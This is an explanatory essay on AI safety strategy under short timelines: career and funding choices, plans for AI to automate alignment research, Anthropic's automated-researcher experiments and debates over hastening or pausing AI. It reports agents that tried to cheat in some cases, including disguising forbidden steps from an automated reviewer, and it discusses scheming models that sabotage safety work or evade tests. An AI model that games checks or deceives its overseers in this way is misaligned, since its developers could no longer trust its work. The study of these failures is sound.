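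Jurkovic wrote his post at the end of 2024, when his median date for AGI was the end of 2027, and drew on workshops with about 50 participants. He advised people to "speedrun everything", meaning that anyone planning to do one thing as preparation for another should consider doing the second now. For example, someone planning to spend a year at an ordinary machine learning company to earn the credentials for a job at a frontier laboratory should consider applying to the laboratory now. He also advised outside researchers to multiply the importance of their research by the chance that a laboratory will use it. A project that could reduce some risk by 5 points but has a 2% chance of adoption is then worth 0.1 points, while one that could reduce it by 1 point and has a 20% chance is worth 0.2.

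Some of his advice depended on his forecast that the US government would lock down the leading companies in late 2026, after which safety researchers would need security clearances. He therefore told readers to avoid drugs and debt and to limit unnecessary foreign contacts. A person who followed this advice would have given up some friendships based on a forecast about government policy as well as one about AI.

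In a post written after July 2026, Jurkovic moved from preparation to immediate tasks. He argued that most nontechnical people in AI safety were pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and should probably switch to pressing the laboratories or the California state government for a slowdown. He thought lobbying in Washington made sense mainly after an incident about ten times as severe as the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For technical researchers outside the laboratories, he recommended measuring how far companies had automated their research and investigating incidents from inside the companies.

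### What changed in 2026

Funders made the clearest changes. Claire Zabel's career follows the order that Ord recommended. According to her Coefficient Giving staff page, she ran the organisation's field-building team from 2018 to 2024 and now leads the Short Timelines Special Projects team, which looks for initiatives that would help most if transformative AI arrives soon.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports faster decisions too. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It has also begun to create organisations it thinks should exist, and hopes people now at frontier companies will found some of them.

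*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and check suitable projects. The post was written to recruit people for those jobs, which was a reason to stress their importance. If the claim is right, hiring grantmakers is a form of preparation that would help almost immediately.

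Much AI safety funding depends on the companies whose products it is meant to make safe. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of donations was waiting for AI companies to list their shares. Anthropic had done so by 26 November, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen asks how likely the leading laboratories are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and notes that funders outside the laboratories probably have large investments in AI too. One of the people he consulted replied that such a loss might not matter, because money would be worth less if AI had stalled.

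That reply fits programmes like S better than programmes like L. If AI stalls, slow programmes like L have time to mature, but they need money for years of salaries. A fund that holds AI shares would be short of money in that case, and would have plenty if AI takes off, when only programmes like S can help. Selling some of the shares early would hedge against this but leave the fund less to spend if AI takes off.

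80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, had become much more insistent by late 2026. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez says she used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether they should leave other good causes for AI safety, but will no longer hedge. She asks listeners who could make the move to have a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She takes her recommendations from Zabel, who thinks most people should be influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move very fast, or doing safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of her organisation's biggest funders and also supports some of the groups she names.

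Rodriguez supports the deadline with a calculation of Zabel's. If changing careers takes three months, a person with only a year left has nine useful months, and each month of delay costs more than 10% of them. The figure depends almost entirely on the horizon:

| Time left | Useful months after a three-month switch | Share lost by waiting one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 11% |
| 3 years | 33 | 3% |
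| 10 years | 117 | 0.9% |

Someone unsure which row she is in has some reason to hurry, because the loss from waiting is large in the first case and small in the others. But the calculation leaves out the people who try to switch and fail. Suppose that one applicant in five finds useful work and that each spends three months of full-time effort trying. In a one-year world, five applicants then spend 15 months to supply one person for nine months, and that person also gives up nine months of her old work. The attempt therefore replaces 24 months of other work with nine months of safety work. It is worthwhile only if a month of safety work does more than about 2.7 times as much good as a month of their previous work.

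Rodriguez thinks it does far more good than that, given the stakes. She also says that many safety organisations cannot find the right people, which suggests that the shortage is of particular skills rather than willing applicants. Although her appeal is urgent, she advises newcomers to prepare first by learning the field, writing, and building side projects.

### Exhaustion, savings and choices that last

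Rodriguez would like to spend the next year working normal hours and thinking about having a second child, but has decided not to. She warns that applicants may hear nothing back, and says some of the worst moments of her twenties came while she was applying for jobs of this kind. Her colleagues who advise people on switching say a fair number drop out when they see how much work it takes.

She tells people in other fields that they can return to their old work if the world gets through this. That is true for many jobs, but less so for a charity that loses its director halfway through a vaccination campaign, or for a couple who put off having a child and find two years later that they no longer can.

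Working too hard can do harm even before crunch time begins. Shlegeris wrote in 2023 that he had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive. Jurkovic, despite his advice to speedrun everything, told readers not to sacrifice their health, because they would need to be in good shape deep into takeoff. He thought people should keep much the same habits with a three-year horizon as with a ten-year one.

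His own forecast moved twice in 2026. In February an edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* put his median for AGI at the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he moved it back to around the end of 2027. Other experts' forecasts shifted too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, the mood was already well into another change.

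A student who read Jurkovic's post in January 2025, with two years of her degree left, might have dropped out. If she had stayed, she would have graduated at the beginning of 2027, before the date that persuaded her to leave. Another student might have seen the February 2026 edit, decided there was time, and enrolled that autumn on a two-year master's course. By November, Jurkovic's median date was earlier than this second student's graduation. Neither decision was foolish given the forecast at the time, but both students would have done better with a plan that still worked if the forecast moved two years in either direction. A year's leave from university is such a plan if the university will keep the place open.

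Delaney also argues for acting on short timelines because, as evidence arrives, it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse. This is plausible for research topics. Somebody who spends 2027 on a quick project can start a slow one in 2028, whereas nobody can recover the years needed for a slow project she never began. The reverse is often true of personal decisions. A worker who keeps paying into a pension can stop if the evidence for short timelines gets stronger, but she can't get the pension back once she has spent it.

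Jurkovic expected money to be useful for seizing opportunities during takeoff, but did not know what use it would be afterwards. A reader who offered him a $10,000 bet against an early date for superintelligence said that people with his views might do better to borrow from a bank. A loan costs little if the world changes radically before repayment is due. Jurkovic declined the bet for the time being, and thought that safety workers should probably avoid debt because it could affect their security clearances. Borrowers would also still owe the money if superintelligence arrived later than they expected.

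### Preparation that suits any date

One reply to these difficulties is that much of the preparation is useful whenever the period comes. Researchers who sleep well, learn new tools quickly and know how to work with their colleagues will do better work whether it comes in 2027 or 2045. People don't need a forecast to justify this preparation, although expecting the period soon is a good reason to start now.

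In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney sets out his plans as Coefficient Giving's new head of public policy. He wants to strengthen the institutions that will have to manage advanced AI, and to have well-tested proposals ready for when important changes become possible. Because nobody knows when that will be or who will then be in power, he wants coalitions that include both parties. A draft law can be useful a month or ten years after it is written, if people keep it up to date. It makes sense for the same funder to employ both Watney and Zabel, because each covers a case in which the other's work might fail.

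Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Programme S passes this test and programme L fails it. Taken strictly, the test would also rule out every programme that needs several years, including some worth running because the period may well come later. It works better for one person's plans, or for a whole portfolio, than for each project in a portfolio.

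People can often redesign a slow programme so that it passes, or comes closer. Suppose L would still be worth 2 if the period interrupted it, because its students had learned something useful in the first year or its researchers had published as they went. Its expected value is then 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and it beats S when *p* is above 25%, rather than 40%. With a weight of 2 on the short case, the threshold is 40%, rather than 57%. A master's programme is therefore a better bet if it teaches the most useful material first instead of in the final term, and the change may have no downside.

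The argument that some work is useful on any timeline has a limit, because almost anything can look useful to someone who already planned to do it. Learning mathematics, saving money and managing well all help in some way, whenever AI arrives. But an hour someone spends on general skills in 2027 is an hour they can't spend testing a model that a company will release that summer.

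## The plan to have AI do safety research during the period

People hope AI will do some of the work they leave for the decisive period. Ajeya Cotra described such a plan in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. She thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of it in their published safety plans. At the time of the interview, Cotra was still advising Coefficient Giving and wanted to know how a funder could take part.

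### What Cotra would have the AI do

The plan starts when people learn that AI systems do all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten or twenty years might then take one or two. The systems doing the research might not yet be very dangerous, but their successors soon could be. Before then, Cotra wants companies to move as much AI labour as they can from building more capable systems to protective work. Each generation of AI would help people align and control the next.

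Alignment comes first on her list because the other tasks depend on AI systems that follow instructions and report honestly. AI could also search power grids and weapons systems for security flaws, so engineers can fix them before attackers find them. It could help people detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. It could also help people make decisions together, for example by finding policies most people would accept or terms on which countries might share the resources of space.

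Many people who worry about AI dismiss the plan because it relies on AI to solve a problem that AI creates. Cotra replies that this kind of approach has worked before. For example, cars helped criminals get away, but the police got cars too. She concedes that people had more than a year to adapt to cars.

Wiblin suggested that alignment was the worst job to give an AI that might be misaligned, because it could sabotage the work. Cotra thought the problem was no smaller for other jobs. For example, an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon would also have a reason to do poor work on biodefence.

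Before the period begins, she would have people do the work AI will be least able to speed up. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build, however good the planning. She thinks it also takes years for something like a treaty between the United States and China to become an option that officials would think of, and that AI can usefully work out the details only after that. She also wants governments to adopt AI sooner, because red tape could leave regulators with "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have fast cars.

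Funders also need to prepare. At the time, more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money paid for people's salaries. Cotra thought that in a few years most of it might buy AI labour instead. But a company well ahead of its rivals might keep its best model to itself, or charge a very high price because it wanted the computing power to train the next one. Owning chips or Nvidia shares can protect a fund against high prices, but not against a refusal to sell. Wiblin suspected that a funder would hesitate anyway, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed, and added that a proposal at her organisation usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval.

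### Help that arrives before the danger

The plan depends on AI becoming good at safety research before it becomes too powerful to control. Cotra described a scenario in which this could fail. Companies might build systems that are brilliant at making models learn from fewer examples but useless for anything else. Everyone might then know for six months that crunch time had begun and still have no AI that could help with safety research. The narrow systems might then happen to find a training method that quickly produces a general superintelligence.

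She expects a milder version of this problem. AI improves fastest at tasks where developers can quickly check the result, such as writing code that runs, and may lag at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. But much safety research resembles ordinary machine learning, and her friends who do this research were already getting large speed-ups from AI in 2025. Once AI can do most AI research, companies could also have it work on the skills it still lacks.

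The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more confident that capable help will exist. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he expects any AI that could seize control from humans to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. He calls AI that does such research safely an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product", and thinks it is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. But his argument shows only that capable help will exist by the time AI is dangerous. Both could arrive at the same moment, which would leave no time to use the help.

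### How a faster takeoff shrinks the interval

Cotra's plan requires AI to take at least six months or a year to go from useful to uncontrollable, even if nobody slows development down. If that took only days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time to redirect anything.

An invented example shows how the interval depends on speed. Suppose the step from helpful AI to uncontrollable AI would take 48 months at the pace of research before AI sped it up, and a company needs three months to recognise the situation and reassign its AI systems. If safety research speeds up as much as everything else, the amount of safety research the company completes is the time left after the delay multiplied by the speed-up.

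| Speed of AI progress | Length of interval | Time left after the delay | Safety research done, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 months | 21 months | 42 |
| 4 times | 12 months | 9 months | 36 |
| 8 times | 6 months | 3 months | 24 |
| 16 times | 3 months | None | 0 |

At four times the old pace, the company still gets most of the research done, because the AI systems work faster too. At sixteen times, the company is still reassigning the AI systems when the interval ends. Work that AI cannot speed up runs short of time at much smaller speedups. For example, there is enough time to negotiate a ten-month treaty in the first row, but not in the second.

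The table assumes that AI progress runs at a constant speed. If it ran at twice the old pace for the first half of the step and eight times the old pace for the second, the interval would last 12 + 3 = 15 months, and AI could help most in only the last three.

### Starting before the alarm

Companies can shorten the delay in advance. In the example, cutting it from three months to one would allow two months of research at sixteen times the old pace, or 32 months' worth, instead of none. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in 2025 that people should start automating safety work immediately. He thought that a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI became the best or the worst technology humanity had ever built, and that people would need working tools at the start of that period.

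Hobbhahn distinguished between pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people have designed, and research automation, in which AI does the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. Tests of model behaviour suit pipeline automation. Researchers work out once how to write a scenario that tempts a model to deceive its user, and AI then writes thousands of variations, runs them and grades the answers. When a better model comes out, staff can use it in the pipeline and get better tests the same day. Hobbhahn thought the models of 2025 were already good enough to automate many such pipelines, including some for monitoring, but he was much more sceptical that they could do research on their own.

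Hobbhahn thought companies could still prepare for that. Staff would have to choose among thousands of AI proposals with little time to understand each one, so they would need measures of success that an AI could not easily game. They would also need well-specified projects ready to hand over. He wanted to know which safety methods would reliably improve with a billion dollars' worth of computing power. He expected later systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but thought it would still be worthwhile if it gave defenders a head start of a few months, so that each generation of AI could immediately begin work on the safety of the next.

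### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, AI agents were doing research of Hobbhahn's second kind on some problems. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described agents that outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a broader experiment. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten failures in small open-weight models:

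- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
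- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, looked at the score and tried again. The agents shared their results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

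fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 would close 0.45 of the 0.60 gap, or 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of about 57%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

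Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. Researchers at the frontier laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have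 had better ideas.

Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. It compares the agents, which closed 85% of the deception gap, with humans, who closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method on deception was 20% better than the best human method.

In further runs, the researchers gave agents a human idea to start from, but this did not improve the results. Human guidance still mattered because people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

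In one test close to what Cotra has in mind, a weaker AI tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, which is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet was optimising against the same auditing tool that produced the final score, and the tool covered only the ten failures.

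A monitor found that the agents had attempted to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods reported as successes came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that later ones might.

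### Work that is hardest to check

All ten failures had benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. The main objection to the plan is that the most important alignment work is the hardest to check.

Carlsmith explains the difficulty by comparing ways of judging research. Much research on AI capabilities is judged only by whether a number went up. In ordinary science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think about the answer, as philosophers do, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Much alignment research is ordinary science, but some is conceptual because, for example, nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do once it could take over.

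A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. A company can ultimately judge its progress on capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and one failure could leave no chance to try again.

In reply, Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to make the rest easier to check. AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of checking. For example, they could use problems whose answers the experimenters already know to test whether an AI assistant helps a person judge research more accurately. They could also study how to detect scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Carlsmith admits that such methods may have limits, and doubts that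 any assistant could enable an average online gig worker to evaluate new work in string theory. He is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems in automating other sciences and have a commercial reason to solve them, although they may do so too late.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less optimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to mislead anyone. Developers train AI to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the judges miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human would make, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

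They also worry about how people will combine the evidence. If five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. If they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognises tests, all five will miss it 20% of the time, the same as a single test. Many copies of one AI are especially likely to make the same errors in their research.

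Other sciences correct such mistakes by trial and error. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments and a better theory undermined it. But a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe might discover the error only after deploying the model.

Carlsmith's strategy works only if checking methods that succeed on problems with known answers also succeed on problems without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider this an open research problem. Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. When Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins that September, it admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment that severe. The company then added tests for the behaviour, so trial and error worked, but with models incapable of taking over.

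Cotra sees two bad options if people have no reliable way to check an AI's results. They can inspect everything, which limits AI research to the speed of its inspectors, or they can trust the AI and give it the power to take over. Carlsmith adds that checking isn't enough if an AI is scheming, because it could withhold its best ideas.

### Who pays for the work

Even if these problems can be solved, a developer has to assign enough AI labour to safety. Cotra thinks this is where the plan is most likely to fail. A company might have AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and assign only 100 of them to safety. It could truthfully say that it had more safety researchers than ever, although they would be 0.1% of its workforce. None of the companies had committed to a particular share, and each would then be under great pressure from competitors.

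She was doubtful about forcing them. A law could require companies to spend half their computing power on safety, but regulators would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counted. If the companies agreed on a share among themselves, they might break competition law.

In July 2023 OpenAI launched a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence, partly by having AI automate alignment research. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, according to Quartz, and one person said OpenAI never made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

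Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). John Schulman, one of the company's founders, took over the research.

The promise would have lost much of its value even if OpenAI had kept it, because it was for a share of the computing power the company had secured in 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 1% of the total after three years. A commitment for crunch time would therefore have to be a share of the computing power the company has at that point.

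Cotra would prefer companies to increase the share steadily as AI improves, so that they don't need a sudden change at the end. She would also like them to disclose how much human and AI labour they devote to safety and to capabilities. Those figures would still depend on what each company counts as safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model easier to sell.

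## Whether to hasten the period or delay it

People could try to improve the odds of Cotra's plan by changing when the period between useful and uncontrollable AI comes, how long it lasts and what happens during it. Most writers on AI safety want this period to come later, but a few have argued that it should come sooner.

### The argument for an early endgame

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes sets out the argument for hastening the endgame, meaning the last phase before AGI, in order to reject it. He accepts that some safety work has to wait until then. For example, nobody can look for bugs in AGI source code before it is written.

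Some people conclude that they should bring the endgame on quickly so that they can start this work. When a reader complained that hardly anyone seriously believes that, Byrnes added a more careful version with three steps:

1. Safety work done in the endgame is what matters most.
2. That work is more likely to succeed if the endgame comes sooner.
3. People should therefore make the endgame come as soon as possible.

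People usually support the second step with the idea of an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines this as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. Suppose one copy of an AGI needs 10,000 chips. If researchers discover how to build it when the world has 20,000 suitable chips, they can run two copies, but if the world has 20 million by then, they can run 2,000 almost at once. On this view, an early discovery gives people longer to adapt because a shortage of hardware holds AI back.

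Kaj Sotala argued more broadly in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022) that working on capabilities now would give alignment researchers longer to study relevant systems. He thought the work would go more slowly now than in a future with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain. He had given up research on AI strategy because he could not tell which of his assumptions would hold for a real AGI. As an example of research on relevant systems, he cited Redwood Research's study of language models, which did not exist before the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. If deep learning had arrived later and developed faster, Redwood would have had less time to study them.

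Sotala also thought that better models give their developers reasons to care about alignment. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave confident nonsense when it could not answer a question correctly. Even a company that only wanted accurate answers would have to work on this problem, which is close to deception.

Rohin Shah, the other researcher Byrnes cites, objected to strategies for slowing AI down. He thought they would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over, because computers and algorithms would keep improving during the delay. He also expected them to penalise careful companies most. If the public demanded limits on "AGI companies", for example, the limits might apply to companies with safety teams but not to competitors who said they were only building powerful tools. Both are reasons not to delay, but they don't show that anyone should hurry.

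OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang to defend his company's strategy in February 2023. His statement, which LessWrong members discussed under the title *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, said that short timelines seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects that his plans to expand the chip supply work against this. The example with 10,000 chips per copy supports this objection, because discovering AGI early helps there only because there are few chips. A company that speeds up both the discovery of AGI and the production of chips may get an early endgame that is just as sudden.

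### What Byrnes's replies establish

Byrnes compares hastening the endgame to having every alignment and strategy researcher hibernate for some years before resuming work. It would be better for them to work through those years as well. He points to many projects that people could do right away, including 200 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Even a researcher who needs to know how AGI will work can plan for each possibility until somebody publishes the answer.

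The comparison defeats the simple argument but not Sotala's, because it assumes that the endgame lasts equally long whenever it starts, and Sotala thinks an early one would last longer. A reader of his post illustrated the choice with made-up numbers. In one world, researchers have ten years but don't see the kind of AI that will become AGI until the last two. In the other, they have six years and see it throughout. If a year with the right kind of AI is worth *v* ordinary years, the totals are 8 + 2*v* and 6*v* ordinary years.

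| Value of a year with the right kind of AI | Ten years, two with it | Six years, all with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 |

The shorter period is better if *v* is above 2. Sotala could reasonably believe that it is, since he had given up strategy research for lack of such systems.

Byrnes replies to this version that nobody knows enough about the order of future bottlenecks to say that an early endgame would be longer. Sotala lists a better understanding of the brain among the things that would make later progress sudden. Byrnes asks why researchers shouldn't equally pursue that understanding now, to make the endgame start sooner. He also expects that existing hardware is more than enough for a fast takeoff once somebody finds the right algorithms. If so, hurrying cannot prevent an overhang.

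Byrnes could be wrong about the hardware, but his uncertainty about bottlenecks still counts against hastening the endgame. Anyone who brings it forward is certain to lose years of preparation and may not gain any extra time near the end.

He also rejects the first step, because endgame researchers will lack time even if they know more. A company may expect that if it delays deployment, someone less careful will go ahead. Hiring ten times as many people does not make research ten times as fast, and the later recruits are likely to know less. New concepts can take years to develop and more years to win acceptance, as evolution and plate tectonics did. Researchers might see a model deceive them and still not know how to stop it, or find that they have to rebuild the system from scratch. By then, a safer design may be too far behind to catch up.

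A reader of Byrnes's post proposed a version of the argument that these replies do not fully answer. It assumes that AI systems will do much of the safety research, and that what matters is how much of their labour goes to it. If three companies have the most powerful models and one of them, Anthropic, concentrates on safety, perhaps a third of automated research will be about safety. Two years later, eight companies might have such models, and the share might be an eighth. Starting the period earlier could then be better, even though human researchers would have two fewer years to work.

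The reader made up these numbers and counted all of Anthropic's automated research as safety work. If Anthropic instead devotes 30% of its AI labour to safety, every other company devotes 5%, and all have the same amount of AI labour, safety gets about 13% of the total with three companies and 8% with eight. Waiting still lowers safety's share, but by about two fifths rather than more than three fifths. The argument also assumes that AI can do trustworthy safety research as soon as the period starts. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that speeding up abilities useful for alignment research should not be a priority at present, partly because more capable models will probably acquire them anyway.

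The AI safety company Conjecture objects more generally that closing an overhang itself advances AI. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step. Conjecture claims that progress was much slower while only a small group knew about the technique. A reader doubted this, because the technique seems to have spread once models were good enough to benefit from it.

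The same reader suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the end forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and training new staff take time in any case. People would lose one year now and get half a year back later, so they would break even if a later year was worth twice as much as a present one. The reader thought a later year was worth more, but still guessed that faster progress had become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

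Sotala's argument may have been stronger in 2015 than it is today. Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had no general-purpose language model of that power to study. By 2026 they had a great deal to study, and Anthropic's agents were already running alignment experiments on other models. Hurrying towards still more capable systems would therefore add less now, and it would shorten the time left to learn from existing systems.

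### What more time is good for

Zach Stein-Perlman's 2023 post *Slowing AI* starts from the common claim that time is more valuable shortly before companies deploy critical models. He thinks this is roughly right, but that the difference in value depends on what people want the time for.

Researchers can use extra time to do technical safety work and to work out what laboratories and governments should do. Governments can respond to AI, and he expects their responses to help on average, though some might not. Companies and officials can understand the danger better and act on their beliefs. The safety field can recruit people and gain influence. A company that already has the critical model can also take on the "alignment tax", the extra work needed to make a model safe.

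Only the work of fixing a model has to wait for the end, because a laboratory cannot spend three months fixing a model that does not exist. Recruitment has to happen early, since someone who enters the field a month before deployment will contribute little. Technical research falls somewhere between the two. It can start early, but researchers will later have more powerful models to help them and a clearer idea of which problems to work on.

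Stein-Perlman lists other differences that could raise or lower the value of time near the end. Governments and companies will be more aware of AI risk, and new opportunities may appear. But more people will be trying to influence the outcome, so each may have less effect, and the world may be changing so fast that everyone struggles to keep up. Many of the benefits also depend on people realising that they are near the end.

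One reader of the post suggested looking now for ways to keep crunch time stable for a very long time. Researchers would then have both the knowledge available in the endgame and the time that Byrnes fears they will lack.

### A delay that shortens the end

A slowdown may reduce this valuable late time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases the compute overhang. Chip factories keep working while the laboratories wait, so the laboratories can train much larger models when the moratorium ends. A participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* said that powerful AI might then come later "but crunch time is shortened".

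To illustrate how large this effect would have to be, suppose a pause adds 12 months before the decisive period and a month within that period is worth four ordinary months.

| Months the pause removes from the period | Gain before it | Loss within it | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | −12 |

In the last row, people get six more months in total but are still worse off. If a month in the period were worth only two ordinary months, the same pause would leave them neither better nor worse off.

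AI Impacts gives two conditions for a limit on training to cause rapid progress later. Somebody must suddenly reverse or evade the limit, and progress must then be able to largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit. A government could prevent the first condition by raising the limit in small steps. The second condition may not hold either, because developers learn from each generation of models, and ten times as many chips would not immediately replace the experience they missed.

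The overhang matters much less if the pause lasts until AGI arrives. One participant in another discussion imagined a limit on training just below the size needed for AGI. Developers would then reach AGI gradually, without a sudden jump, by improving algorithms and giving models more computing power when they run. This would work only if the limit were set at the right level and almost everyone obeyed it.

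For some people, these calculations don't matter. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, calls racing ahead to avoid an overhang "suicidal" because people are too far from a solution to alignment. If nobody can solve alignment during crunch time, whether it is short or long, making it a few months longer is no reason to start it early. The overhang argument is strongest for someone who thinks alignment is difficult but that a few good months could decide whether it is solved.

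### Spending a lead early or late

Stein-Perlman thinks slowing AI now mostly does not interfere with slowing it later. Government rules that slow dangerous AI make similar rules more likely in the future. His main exception is a leading laboratory's head start, because the laboratory can stop work and let its competitors catch up only once.

Suppose a company is six months ahead and can use that lead to work on safety instead of capabilities. Each month of safety work is worth 1 if done now and 4 if done just before deploying a critical model. Using the whole lead now is worth 6, and using it later would be worth 24. But competitors may copy the company's methods and halve its lead, leaving three months worth 12. Managers may also decide at the last moment to deploy anyway. If they are less than 50% likely to use the remaining three months for safety, the company should use its whole lead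 now.

This is an argument against trusting a company that says it is saving its lead for the end, unless it has made a commitment that outsiders can check. It is also a reason to prefer measures that slow everyone. Stein-Perlman compares three ways to slow progress. A temporary ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁵ operations would stop the leaders and let others catch up to the limit. Raising the price of computing power would slow all laboratories about equally. Making it harder for ideas to spread would slow the followers most, which would preserve the leaders' head start.

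Preserving a lead has political drawbacks. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, argues that governments should slow AI down, but also expresses pride in the companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It describes as "dark" a future in which two companies control access to AI. Yet the spread of powerful models shortens the leaders' head start. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that international restraint also tends to concentrate power, in this case in whoever is still allowed to develop AI. It warns too that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments, and that a badly run slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

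### The decision in 2026

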